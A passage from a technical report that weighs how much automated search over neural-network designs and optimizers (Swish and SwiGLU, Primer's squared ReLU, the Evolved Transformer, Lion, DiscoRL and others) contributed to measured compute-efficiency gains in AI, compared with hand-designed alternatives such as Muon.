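Swish beat ReLU on all five networks, but on each one some older function came within 0.2 points of Swish or did better. Swish's advantage was consistency. PReLU, which learns a slope for negative inputs, did well on the small networks and less well on two of the larger ones, while Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, did the reverse. Softplus also failed badly on translation. A researcher choosing one function for everything had good reason to choose Swish, but much less reason to expect a large saving in compute.

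### People had already proposed it

Two groups had already proposed x·sigmoid(x), which is Swish with β fixed at 1. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values in the network to zero. They imagined keeping each input x with probability Φ(x), the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The average result is x·Φ(x), which they named GELU. Since Φ closely resembles a sigmoid, they offered x·sigmoid(1.702x), which is Swish with β = 1.702, as a quick approximation. They also tried x·sigmoid(x), which they called SiLU, and found that it did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

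Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the same formula eight months before the Swish paper, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their earlier work on game-playing programs had used a network whose output was a sum of terms z·sigmoid(z), and they turned that term into an activation function, SiLU. In a simplified version of Tetris, small networks averaged 214 points with SiLU and 191 with ReLU. In deeper networks the averages were nearly equal (217 and 215).

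Ramachandran and colleagues credit Elfwing's team with the β = 1 case. They added the adjustable β and broad evidence that the function works in large networks. The adjustable β made little difference. When they let one network learn it, the values clustered around 1, and on four English-to-German translation tests the fixed version averaged 29.6 BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations), compared with 29.3 for both the learned version and ReLU. Language models generally use β = 1, a function that people had already published. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to originate from an automated search, which fairly describes how Google arrived at it. By the counterfactual test, however, the search contributed publicity and testing, not the formula.

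### The gate and the function inside it

After attention, each token's list of numbers x passes through a feed-forward layer. The original version multiplies x by a matrix W, applies an activation function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. A gated version computes a second product, xV, and uses one product to scale the other:

- Ungated: f(xW)·W₂
- Gated: (f(xW) ⊗ xV)·W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced this gate for convolutional language models in 2016, with a sigmoid as f. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer put the gate into the transformer and tried several other functions for f. SwiGLU uses Swish with β = 1, GEGLU uses GELU, and ReGLU uses ReLU.

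A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer narrowed it by a third to keep the comparison fair. The ungated layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights and the gated one 3 × 768 × 2,048, which is the same number, about 4.7 million. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. A year later, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared the same functions in a similar setup with 223 million parameters. Final losses from both experiments, where lower is better, allow a clean separation of gate and function:

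| Function f | Shazeer, no gate | Shazeer, gate | Narang, no gate | Narang, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 | 1.863 | 1.807 |
| Swish (β = 1) | 1.683 | 1.636 | 1.865 | 1.806 |

Adding the gate lowers the loss by 0.032 to 0.059, whichever activation function is used. Replacing ReLU with Swish helps only with a gate, by 0.009 in Shazeer's experiment and 0.026 in Narang's. Shazeer also tried a gate with no activation function, which reached a loss of 1.648. That is 0.029 below the ReLU baseline, compared with 0.041 below it for SwiGLU.

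Swish helps only when the gate is present, so its share of the credit depends on which change comes first. The Shapley value averages over both orders. In Shazeer's results, Swish raises the loss by 0.006 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.009 if it comes second, for an average improvement of 0.0015, about 4% of the total. The same calculation on Narang's results gives 0.013 out of 0.059, or 22%. Both figures are rough because they come from single full-length runs. When Shazeer repeated shorter runs four times, the losses for a given design had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010.

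Even these percentages assume that ReLU was the only alternative to Swish. GELU was also available, and GEGLU did better than SwiGLU by 0.003 in one experiment and worse by 0.001 in the other. Tests of language understanding after further training don't show which is better either. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of such tests, SwiGLU scored higher than GEGLU in Shazeer's experiment (74.6 to 74.0) and lower in Narang's (70.9 to 72.4).

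When the gate came into use, nobody had a good explanation for its success, and Shazeer attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, but looks for them in the gated structure and its effect on training rather than in any special property of Swish.

Model builders mostly settled on SwiGLU, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models. The choice isn't universal. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 uses SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use a gate with GELU. Gemma is close to a real-world example of the counterfactual, a competitive model family that doesn't use the searched function.

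### SwiGLU's share of the total

Gundlach's team measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17x for SwiGLU over ungated GELU, after allowing for its extra parameters. This is a useful check on Narang's comparison, because Shazeer also co-wrote that paper. SwiGLU's share of the 3,360x total for 2023, in log terms, is log 1.17 / log 3,360, or 1.9%.

That estimate is too high if the newer parts of the transformer overlap as much as the retro transformer experiment suggests. If the gains from the four newer parts are scaled down proportionally, so that they multiply to the measured 1.33x instead of the predicted 3.55x, SwiGLU's gain falls to about 1.04x and the share to 0.4%. With the alternative measurement of 2.7x for the four parts together, the share is about 1.4%.

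Swish accounts for only a fraction of this. For small changes, differences in loss are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the compute saved, so the 4% and 22% from the previous calculation can be reused here. The change of baseline matters little because GELU and ReLU are nearly equal without a gate. Using the 22% figure, Swish's share is 22% of 1.9%, or about 0.4% of all the progress in Gundlach's total. After the correction for overlap, it is 22% of 0.4%, or less than 0.1%. With GELU as the alternative, Swish's share is indistinguishable from zero.

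Against the 15.8x total for small models, SwiGLU's uncorrected share is 5.7%, and Swish's part of that is at most 1.3%.

### The Evolved Transformer

Swish came from a search for a single formula, but *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched over the arrangement of whole layers. It used evolution, as the AmoebaNet search had, and tested candidates on translation. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) describes two measures that made this practical. The first population consisted of copies of the ordinary transformer instead of random designs, which gave evolution a strong starting point. The program also stopped training obviously bad candidates early and used the saved compute on promising ones.

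The winning design kept attention but added convolutions and parallel branches. "The Evolved Transformer" (So, Liang and Le) reported that at large size the design matched the transformer's translation quality with half the operations, and at about 7 million parameters it scored 0.7 BLEU higher. If the twofold saving had carried over to language models and added to the other gains, it would have been about 8% of the total gain on a log scale.

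Other teams' comparisons show a smaller lead for the Evolved Transformer in translation. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists 29.8 BLEU for the large Evolved Transformer and 29.2 for a well-trained ordinary transformer. The paper's own method nearly matched the Evolved Transformer, reaching 29.7 after three days of training on eight graphics processors. In *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), the lead is 0.2 points (29.3 to 29.1). That paper puts the cost of the original search at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's TPU chips. It presents a gradient-based search that costs about $1,250 per run and did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

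The Evolved Transformer did worse than the ordinary transformer in Narang's test, which trained models to fill in missing text instead of translating. Its final loss was 1.890, against 1.865 for the ordinary transformer, and it scored lower on all three follow-up tasks. It needed 13% fewer operations but completed 20% fewer training steps per second. EfficientNet had the same mismatch between operations and time.

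Early in training, the Evolved Transformer had the lower loss, 2.233 to 2.245, but it later fell behind. A program that judges candidates by short runs would have picked it. This shows how judging by short runs can fail, though it doesn't prove that the original search failed this way, because that search used a different task.

A design's advantage can depend on model size as well as training time. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) compared how different designs, including the Evolved Transformer, improve as they grow, and found that the best design can change with scale. A design's lead in small models is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead in the larger models that account for most of the measured progress.

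### Primer and squared ReLU

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave its search program much more freedom. The program edited the transformer's code, which was built from basic operations such as addition, logarithm, maximum and matrix multiplication, rather than choosing among ready-made layers. Attention was not available as a single unit, but the program could assemble it. It could even alter ReLU, an instruction that took the maximum of x and a constant set to zero.

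The search aimed to improve training efficiency. Each candidate trained for up to 24 hours on a TPU chip and was scored on how well it then predicted a standard collection of news text. A change that doubled the time per step could still score higher if it cut the number of steps by two thirds. Early stopping reduced the average training time per candidate to about 1.1 hours, so the search could cover roughly 25,000 candidates. The team then retrained the best 100 to pick a winner.

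In the image searches, a random design was usually almost as good as a searched one. In Primer's search space, by contrast, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Search could contribute more here, but it also depended more on human design. It had to start from copies of the transformer because starting from random programs was hopeless.

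The winning program was a mixture of useful and useless changes. One multiplied some values by −1.12 to no effect, and another, which shared weights between queries and keys, generally made the model worse. People then ran ablations in two codebases and found two changes that helped reliably. The first adds a small convolution after the query, key and value projections, so that each of these lists draws on the current token and the two before it. The second squares the output of ReLU:

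squared ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)²

Researchers had studied functions like squared ReLU before, but So and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to show that one was useful in a transformer. If the two matrices W and V in ReGLU are identical, the layer computes max(xW, 0) ⊗ xW, which is squared ReLU. The function therefore provides something like a gate without a third matrix. In their experiments, it did better than SwiGLU and the other gated variants.

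### How much compute Primer saves

The headline saving is 4.2x over T5, a Google transformer, at 537 million parameters. The paper by So and colleagues also includes a stronger baseline, T5++, which adds RMSNorm and SwiGLU to T5. The table gives the thousands of TPU hours each model needed to reach two levels of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | T5++ | Primer | Primer's gain over T5++ |
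|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.2x |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16.5 | 8.3 | 2.0x |

At the first target, T5++ improves on the original T5 by 3.4x, and Primer improves on T5++ by only 1.2x. On a log scale, that second improvement is about 13% of the total gain from T5 to Primer. People could have achieved most of the headline saving in 2020 by adding parts by hand.

Primer's lead rises to 2.0x at the second target, which is only 0.04 lower in loss. A model of fixed size improves more slowly as it approaches its limit, so the weaker model needs much more training to close a small gap. So and colleagues acknowledge that training the baseline for unreasonably long could inflate the saving, and they chose T5's published training length to avoid that criticism. When they instead let each design use its best size for the compute available, the curves were roughly parallel, which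 means a constant gain.

At 1.9 billion parameters, about the size of a small version of GPT-3, Primer needed a third of the compute to match a GELU transformer. On 27 tasks with one worked example each, Primer did better on five, worse on one and about the same on the rest. The comparison had no SwiGLU baseline, so some of the threefold saving probably comes from the choice of baseline.

Primer's changes also worked with other designs, saving 1.5x in a mixture-of-experts model. They helped less in models that read a whole passage before filling in gaps, where Primer only matched the strengthened transformer.

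If Primer's entire lead over T5++ carried over to large language models, it would multiply the 3,360x total by a further 1.2 to 2.0 and account for 2% to 8% of the new total on a log scale. Most open models adopted SwiGLU and left out Primer's changes, so this range estimates what Primer could have contributed. It also includes the gain from Primer's convolutions, so the share from squared ReLU alone would be smaller.

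NVIDIA eventually adopted squared ReLU, without a gate, in Nemotron-4 340B (2024), Nemotron-H (2025) and Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025). Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model quickly, also use it. It is the better example of a searched component in today's language models because, unlike Swish, it had no identical hand-designed version in the years just before. NVIDIA's use shows that it works at large scale, but Primer's experiments are too small to show how much compute it saves there compared with SwiGLU.

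### Counting innovations instead of weighing them

All these shares depend on extrapolated gains, so a plain count is a useful check. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in the initial training of two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett wanted to know how much compute their development had taken and did not sort them by origin, but the list makes that possible:

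| Category | Innovations | With a searched ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 (SwiGLU) |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 |
| Cheaper or faster training steps | 7 | 0 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 |
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | 0 |
| Training methods | 6 | 0 |

By this count, only one of the 36 innovations, or 3%, came even partly from automated search over designs. Thirteen of the 36, such as FlashAttention, perform mathematically equivalent operations faster, so they wouldn't count as progress measured in FLOPs. Without them, the share is one in 23, or 4%.

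Counting components gives the transformer and a text-splitting tool equal weight, so the result is close to the 1.9% from SwiGLU's measured gain partly by luck. The count is still useful because it doesn't depend on extrapolating from tiny models. Automated search could account for a large share of progress in these two models only if SwiGLU contributed far more than anyone has measured, or if the list omits something important.

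The second possibility deserves some weight. Barnett relied on the innovations that developers chose to cite and implement, and could not cover the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google ran most of the searches in this section and might well use more of what they found than it publishes. Barnett also traced each innovation to a single paper and left out the work that paper built on. For instance, the estimated 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations for SwiGLU include Shazeer's experiments but not the search that found Swish. Other innovations on the list could also build on parts found by search, although none of those parts is as well known as Swish. Both models date from 2024, so the count can't include anything found by newer AI agents.

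### Searches that make models cheaper to run

Measuring training compute also misses some of the best results of automated search. Developers train a model once and may then run it for billions of requests, so they have good reason to search for designs that run faster, even when those designs don't reduce training compute.

NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (2024) starts from a finished model and builds a library of more efficient substitutes for each layer, such as attention with fewer keys and values, a narrower feed-forward layer, or no layer at all. It trains each substitute to imitate the layer it would replace. A solver then picks one option per layer to keep quality as high as possible within limits on speed and memory. Applied to Llama 3.1 70B, the search produced a 51-billion-parameter model that kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark performance. The new model had 2.17 times the throughput on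 a single H100 chip, which reduces chip time per token by 54%.

The conversion needed about 45 billion training tokens, or 0.3% of the more than 15 trillion used for the original model. As with DistilBERT, this figure excludes the compute used to train the original. Measures of algorithmic progress include that compute, so by those measures Puzzle only adds to the training compute.

*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports a far larger speedup. Its developers took a pretrained transformer, kept the feed-forward weights fixed, and searched for the few layers where full attention mattered most. They gave the other layers linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory instead of storing all their keys and values. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as comparable open models, with similar or better accuracy. It reached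 that maximum on very long texts, where stored keys and values take up most of the memory. Reading the prompt, which a transformer can do in parallel, was at most 6.1 times faster.

As with SwiGLU, people and search share the credit. People invented linear attention and designed Jet-Nemotron's new attention block, while the search determined where to keep full attention and tuned the block's dimensions to the hardware. Placing a few full-attention layers among many linear-attention ones suits a program better than a person because the problem has a huge number of combinations and a clear measure of success. The resulting layout can also be used directly in a working model.

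These speedups can also shorten reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use after a model's initial training, because it has the model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results. Estimates of algorithmic progress based only on initial training would not include this saving.

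## Searched optimizers and learning rules: Lion against Adam

Automated search has also produced new rules for training networks. The best known is Lion, an optimizer that researchers at Google and UCLA published in 2023 as an alternative to AdamW. They reported compute savings of up to fivefold, but later tests on language models found that Lion trains them about as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Several hand-designed optimizers did better in the same tests. Search has a stronger record in reinforcement learning. There, a Google DeepMind program learned from experience a rule that beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of video games.

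### One step of each optimizer

AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient, while Lion keeps only m. Lion also uses only the sign of the blended gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. In the table, w is the weight, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the rule shrinks the weight. The table leaves out a correction that AdamW applies early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

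| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the new gradient with past ones | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Track the squared gradient | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | None |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η(m/√v + λw) | w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw) |
| Update the stored average | Done in the first step | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

Suppose a weight is 0.5, with m = 0.05 and v = 0.01, and its new gradient is −0.3. Lion and Adam both combine this gradient with m, the running average of past gradients, and get 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015.

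AdamW updates v to 0.01008, whose square root is about 0.100, so m/√v is 0.149. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.001 × (0.149 + 0.05), to 0.49980. Lion replaces 0.015 with its sign, +1. It needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay, so this example uses η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. The weight then falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.5), to 0.49985, and the stored average becomes 0.0465.

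The two rules differ more when the blend is close to zero. If the gradient had been −0.46, the blend would have been −0.001. Ignoring weight decay, AdamW would have raised the weight by only 0.00001, and Lion by its full 0.0001. Noise in the gradient can therefore reverse a full-sized Lion step. Larger batches reduce this noise, which helps explain why Lion does better with them.

### How the search found Lion

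In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used evolution to edit it. Each candidate program was a list of statements that took in the weight, gradient and learning rate and returned an update. It could call about 45 mathematical functions and, like AdamW, keep two stored variables. A mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or changed one of a statement's inputs. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, which evolved in the same way as the designs in the AmoebaNet search, except that each cycle compared two randomly chosen candidates instead of 25.

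Good programs are very rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was far worse than AdamW. When they limited the search to changing AdamW's numerical constants, it did much worse than the full search, even with four times the compute. These results are better evidence for search over designs than most of the image experiments, because they show that neither random sampling nor tuning would have been enough, at least on the small tasks used for scoring.

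Each candidate was tested by training a tiny model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. For language, the model was a two-layer transformer. Before training, the search discarded candidates with errors and recognised those that computed the same thing as an earlier one. About 89% were duplicates, so a run that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. Each run used 100 chips for about 72 hours. Chen's team did five runs, then started another round from the best program, using about 3,000 chip-days in total.

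In many runs, programs kept improving on the search task, which used tiny models, while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. To filter these out, the team tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the search task, and then tested those that beat the baseline on one 100 times larger. The programs could eventually be used on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than the search task.

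Researchers then simplified the winning program. They replaced m/√(m²) with its equivalent, the sign of m, and removed an arcsine and a limit on gradient size because quality did not drop without them. They also merged two averaging steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.99. The program's unrounded constants multiply to 0.998, which would make the average cover several times as many steps, so this part of Lion was partly a human choice.

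The search space also limited what the program could find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it favoured methods similar to existing ones and lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order optimizers such as Shampoo, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of handling each one separately. Matrix-based methods won several of the later comparisons.

### Claimed savings by task

Lion's reported advantage varied widely:

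| Task | Lion's result against AdamW or a similar optimizer |
|---|---|
| Image transformers trained on JFT-300M, a Google image collection | 3x to 5x less compute |
| Diffusion model generating 256×256 images | 2.3x fewer steps |
| Base model for turning text into images | No clear improvement |
| 336-million-parameter language models | 1.6x faster on Wikipedia, 1.5x on books |
| 731-million-parameter language model | 2x faster on books |
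| Language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters | No difference in perplexity |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.45% accuracy, against 76.34% |

The 3x and 5x figures compare a network trained by Lion with one trained by AdamW that had twice as many parameters. When both optimizers trained the same network, the saving was closer to 2x. Lion reached 87.32% on ImageNet after seven passes through the data, and AdamW reached 87.29% after 14. The saving may be larger at a higher target accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier team's version of the same network, trained with AdamW for four million steps, scored below theirs, trained with Lion for one million. But this compares experiments run by two different teams.

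In small experiments with language models, Lion's saving was larger at 731 million parameters than at 336 million. This trend did not continue on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, where models of up to 7.5 billion parameters had the same perplexity throughout training with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Lion's models scored slightly higher on tests with one worked example, by 0.6 points on text-generation tasks at the largest size, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the data is plentiful and of high quality.

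Training conditions also affected the image results. With the image transformer ViT-B/16, Lion's lead over AdamW was 1.96 points under plain training but 0.65 points when the team strongly distorted the training images. The best batch size was 256 for AdamW and 4,096 for Lion.

A count of operations leaves out some of Lion's benefits. Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one setup, this cut the minimum number of chips from 16 to 8. Its steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster.

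### Earlier sign-based methods

Rprop used the sign of the gradient in 1993, long before Lion, and signSGD revived the idea in 2018 to reduce communication between machines training a model together. Adam is also closely related to these methods. If its two averages used only the current gradient g, m/√v would become g/√(g²), which is the sign of g.

The search's own contribution was to use two different blends of past gradients, one to choose the step and another to store. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing them with a single blend, which makes Lion almost identical to signSGD with momentum. On a small image transformer, the change lowered accuracy from 79.46% to about 78.2%, taking Lion from above AdamW's 78.89% to below it. PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an earlier automated search at Google, reached about 77.4%.

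*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a later search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though its winning rule, unlike Lion, kept Adam's scaling by the squared gradient. The agreement between the searches is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later one judged candidates after only 500 training steps, and early results are a poor guide to how well an optimizer performs by the end of training.

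### Independent tests on language models

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on transformers with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter).

They tuned each optimizer separately. Starting close to its inventors' recommended settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length. For other combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match each rival's final loss. The speedup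 is that amount divided by the amount the rival used, and it is a compute-equivalent gain if both optimizers use the same compute per token.

Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better. Its disadvantage grew with model size, though Wen and colleagues tested it only up to 520 million parameters. The best matrix-based optimizers, all hand-designed, reached speedups of 1.3x to 1.4x in that range.

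In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. Lion's results depended heavily on batch size. It did poorly with small batches of 16,000 tokens. With batches of 262,000 tokens, it roughly matched AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model, and beat it when the warmup was longer. That advantage disappeared at 720 million parameters, even with larger batches of about a million tokens. Lion also failed to train properly at the highest learning rate tested, which worked best for several other optimizers.

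The two benchmarks rank different optimizers first. Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and MARS, two hand-designed extensions of Adam, performed best, while Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based methods such as Muon did. Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size and tuning. Both groups agree, however, that Lion loses ground to AdamW as models grow.

AlgoPerf, a public competition, measures training time rather than data or operations. Ten teams entered 18 training methods in its first round. Each method had to reach fixed targets on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, using the same hardware. In the main division, each method got five attempts at choosing settings from ranges that had to be the same for every task. The organisers also ran altered versions of the tasks to penalise methods that worked only on the published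 ones.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, a version of Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a variant of AdamW. The published results list no Lion entry, so they don't show how Lion would have done. The Shampoo result shows that a matrix-based method, of a kind Lion's search space could hardly express, can save substantial training time across many tasks.

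### Untuned baselines and larger models

Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimizers with claimed speedups of 1.4x to 3x over AdamW, most of them 2x. But they sped up AdamW itself by up to 2x by tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe from GPT-3. The recipe's learning rate was 0.0006, while the best rate they found for a model of similar size was 0.008.

Suppose a new optimizer is really 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and its inventors tune it well but leave AdamW at a setting that wastes half its compute. They will measure a 2.2x gain. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from AdamW's poor tuning and 12% from the new optimizer (log 1.1 / log 2.2).

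Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end.

Even a gain measured fairly at small scale can shrink as models grow. Muon's speedup fell from as much as 1.4x at 130 million parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion, which leaves less than 30% of the gain on a log scale. When Wen and colleagues extended their fitted curves to seven billion parameters, they predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW. That prediction is based on 16 runs and goes well beyond the largest model they trained. Gundlach's team studied an older change of optimizer, from plain gradient descent to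 Adam, and found that the gain stayed about the same across their models, which were much smaller than Wen's.

### Muon, the hand-designed rival

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Lion gives every weight a step of the same size, and Muon does something similar for a whole matrix of weights. Any matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical update, a few directions may dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so an update with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 becomes one with strengths near 1. Rare but useful directions then affect the update as much as common ones.

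Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. It blends the new gradient with the stored average to get a matrix X, scales it down, and then typically repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The fixed numbers a, b and c push every singular value towards 1 and leave the directions unchanged. AdamW usually still updates the embeddings (the table of numbers that represent the tokens) and the output layer.

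Comparisons from October 2026 support a real gain from Muon, but only under some conditions. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image transformers, starting each pair from the same weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons. With equal training time, it still led on images, but AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues note that better implementations can reduce the extra time per step to below 10%, so most of this slowdown may be avoidable.

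*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found larger benefits from Muon on downstream tasks. It compares 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. After identical fine-tuning with AdamW, the model pretrained with Muon scored 30.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model pretrained with AdamW scored 27.8%. On MBPP, a programming test, they scored 33.3% and 27.0%. Wen and colleagues had found no such benefit at the same size, with average scores of 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW, but their tests covered general knowledge and reasoning rather than mathematics and code.

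Developers of some very large models have adopted Muon. Wen and colleagues name Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which uses a variant called MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and puts the claimed saving at about 2x. This adoption is a reason to doubt the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at seven billion parameters, but it doesn't establish a 2x saving, because nobody has published a matched AdamW run at that scale.

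### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns from rewards. A learning rule determines how the agent's experience changes its policy, which gives the probability of each action. People usually design these rules around a prediction of future reward, called a value, as in PPO and MuZero.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented a rule, learned from toy environments, that worked to some extent on Atari games. A much larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

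DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, instead of a formula. The agent outputs its policy and other predictions that have no predefined meaning. The meta-network takes a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then updates its weights to move its outputs towards those targets.

At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are useless. Many agents learn with it at once in different games. The program measures how well they do after a series of updates, then uses the chain rule to work backwards through those updates and find changes to the meta-network that would have led to higher rewards. Over time, the agents' predictions come to reflect both upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how varied an agent's future actions will be.

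DiscoRL counts as search over designs under this report's test because its meta-network can represent many different learning rules. It is still a borderline case, since the program only adjusts the weights of a network that people designed. People also designed the agent's architecture, kept a conventional value prediction alongside the new ones, and chose how to measure the distance between outputs and targets.

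According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, researchers trained the first rule, Disco57, with 128 agents on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours (about 2,700 core-days). For a second rule, Disco103, they added two more collections of environments and used 2,048 cores for 60 hours (about 5,100 core-days). Disco57 needed roughly 600 million steps per game, equivalent to only about three full Atari experiments. Human researchers probably run far more than that when they develop a rule, although the two kinds of effort are hard to compare.

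Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where a human player scores about 1, and beat all previously published rules, including MuZero. The figure is an average over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few extreme games. But these were the same games on which the rule had been learned. Results on unfamiliar environments are therefore more informative:

| Environment | Result |
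|---|---|
| ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels | Disco57 beat all published methods in the comparison |
| NetHack, a long and complex dungeon game | Disco57 would have placed third in a 2021 competition |
| Crafter, a survival game | Disco57 was competitive, and Disco103 reached human level |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Disco103 came close to MuZero's best result |

This rule is the strongest case for a searched component in this report. It beat strong hand-designed alternatives, worked on games outside its training set, and improved when the team added more varied environments. Oh and colleagues also report that it works for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to find it.

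Independent evidence is limited and less favourable. An experiment in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared DiscoRL with PPO and with OPEN, another learned method, in 240 runs across two games, five reward scales and eight random starts. DiscoRL beat OPEN in several Breakout settings, but both OPEN and PPO beat DiscoRL in several Freeway settings. The three systems also used different networks and update schedules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. Each run had only 464,000 interactions, compared with about 200 million steps in a full Atari experiment, and a rule found through long training may need more time to show its advantage.

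No published estimate of algorithmic progress includes DiscoRL. The estimates in earlier sections cover only images and text. Researchers who work on games usually report the score after a fixed number of steps, and the compute per step depends on the network and the method. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, someone would have to measure how many operations DiscoRL and the best competing method each need to reach the same score.

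The language-model estimates also can't include any gains from DiscoRL, because they end in 2023, two years before it appeared, and cover only initial training. Wen and colleagues say that initial training made up more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, and that the reinforcement learning added for its successor R1 cost comparatively little. Developers have since put more resources into reinforcement learning, so a better rule could matter more now. However, the evidence for DiscoRL comes mostly from games with a fixed set of actions, and it is unclear whether the rule would help train a language model.

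### Lion's share of measured progress

Lion's only named production use is in Google's model for predicting clicks on search ads. Chen and colleagues reported this use in 2023, and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives the same example. The large language models named above that have moved away from AdamW use Muon.

Lion was also absent from the experiments behind Gundlach's 3,360x total for language models, so its share of that total as it stands is zero. The table shows what the share would have been if developers had switched to Lion and its gain had multiplied the total:

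| Assumed gain from Lion | Basis | Log share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95x | Roughly the worst result from Wen and colleagues | −0.6% |
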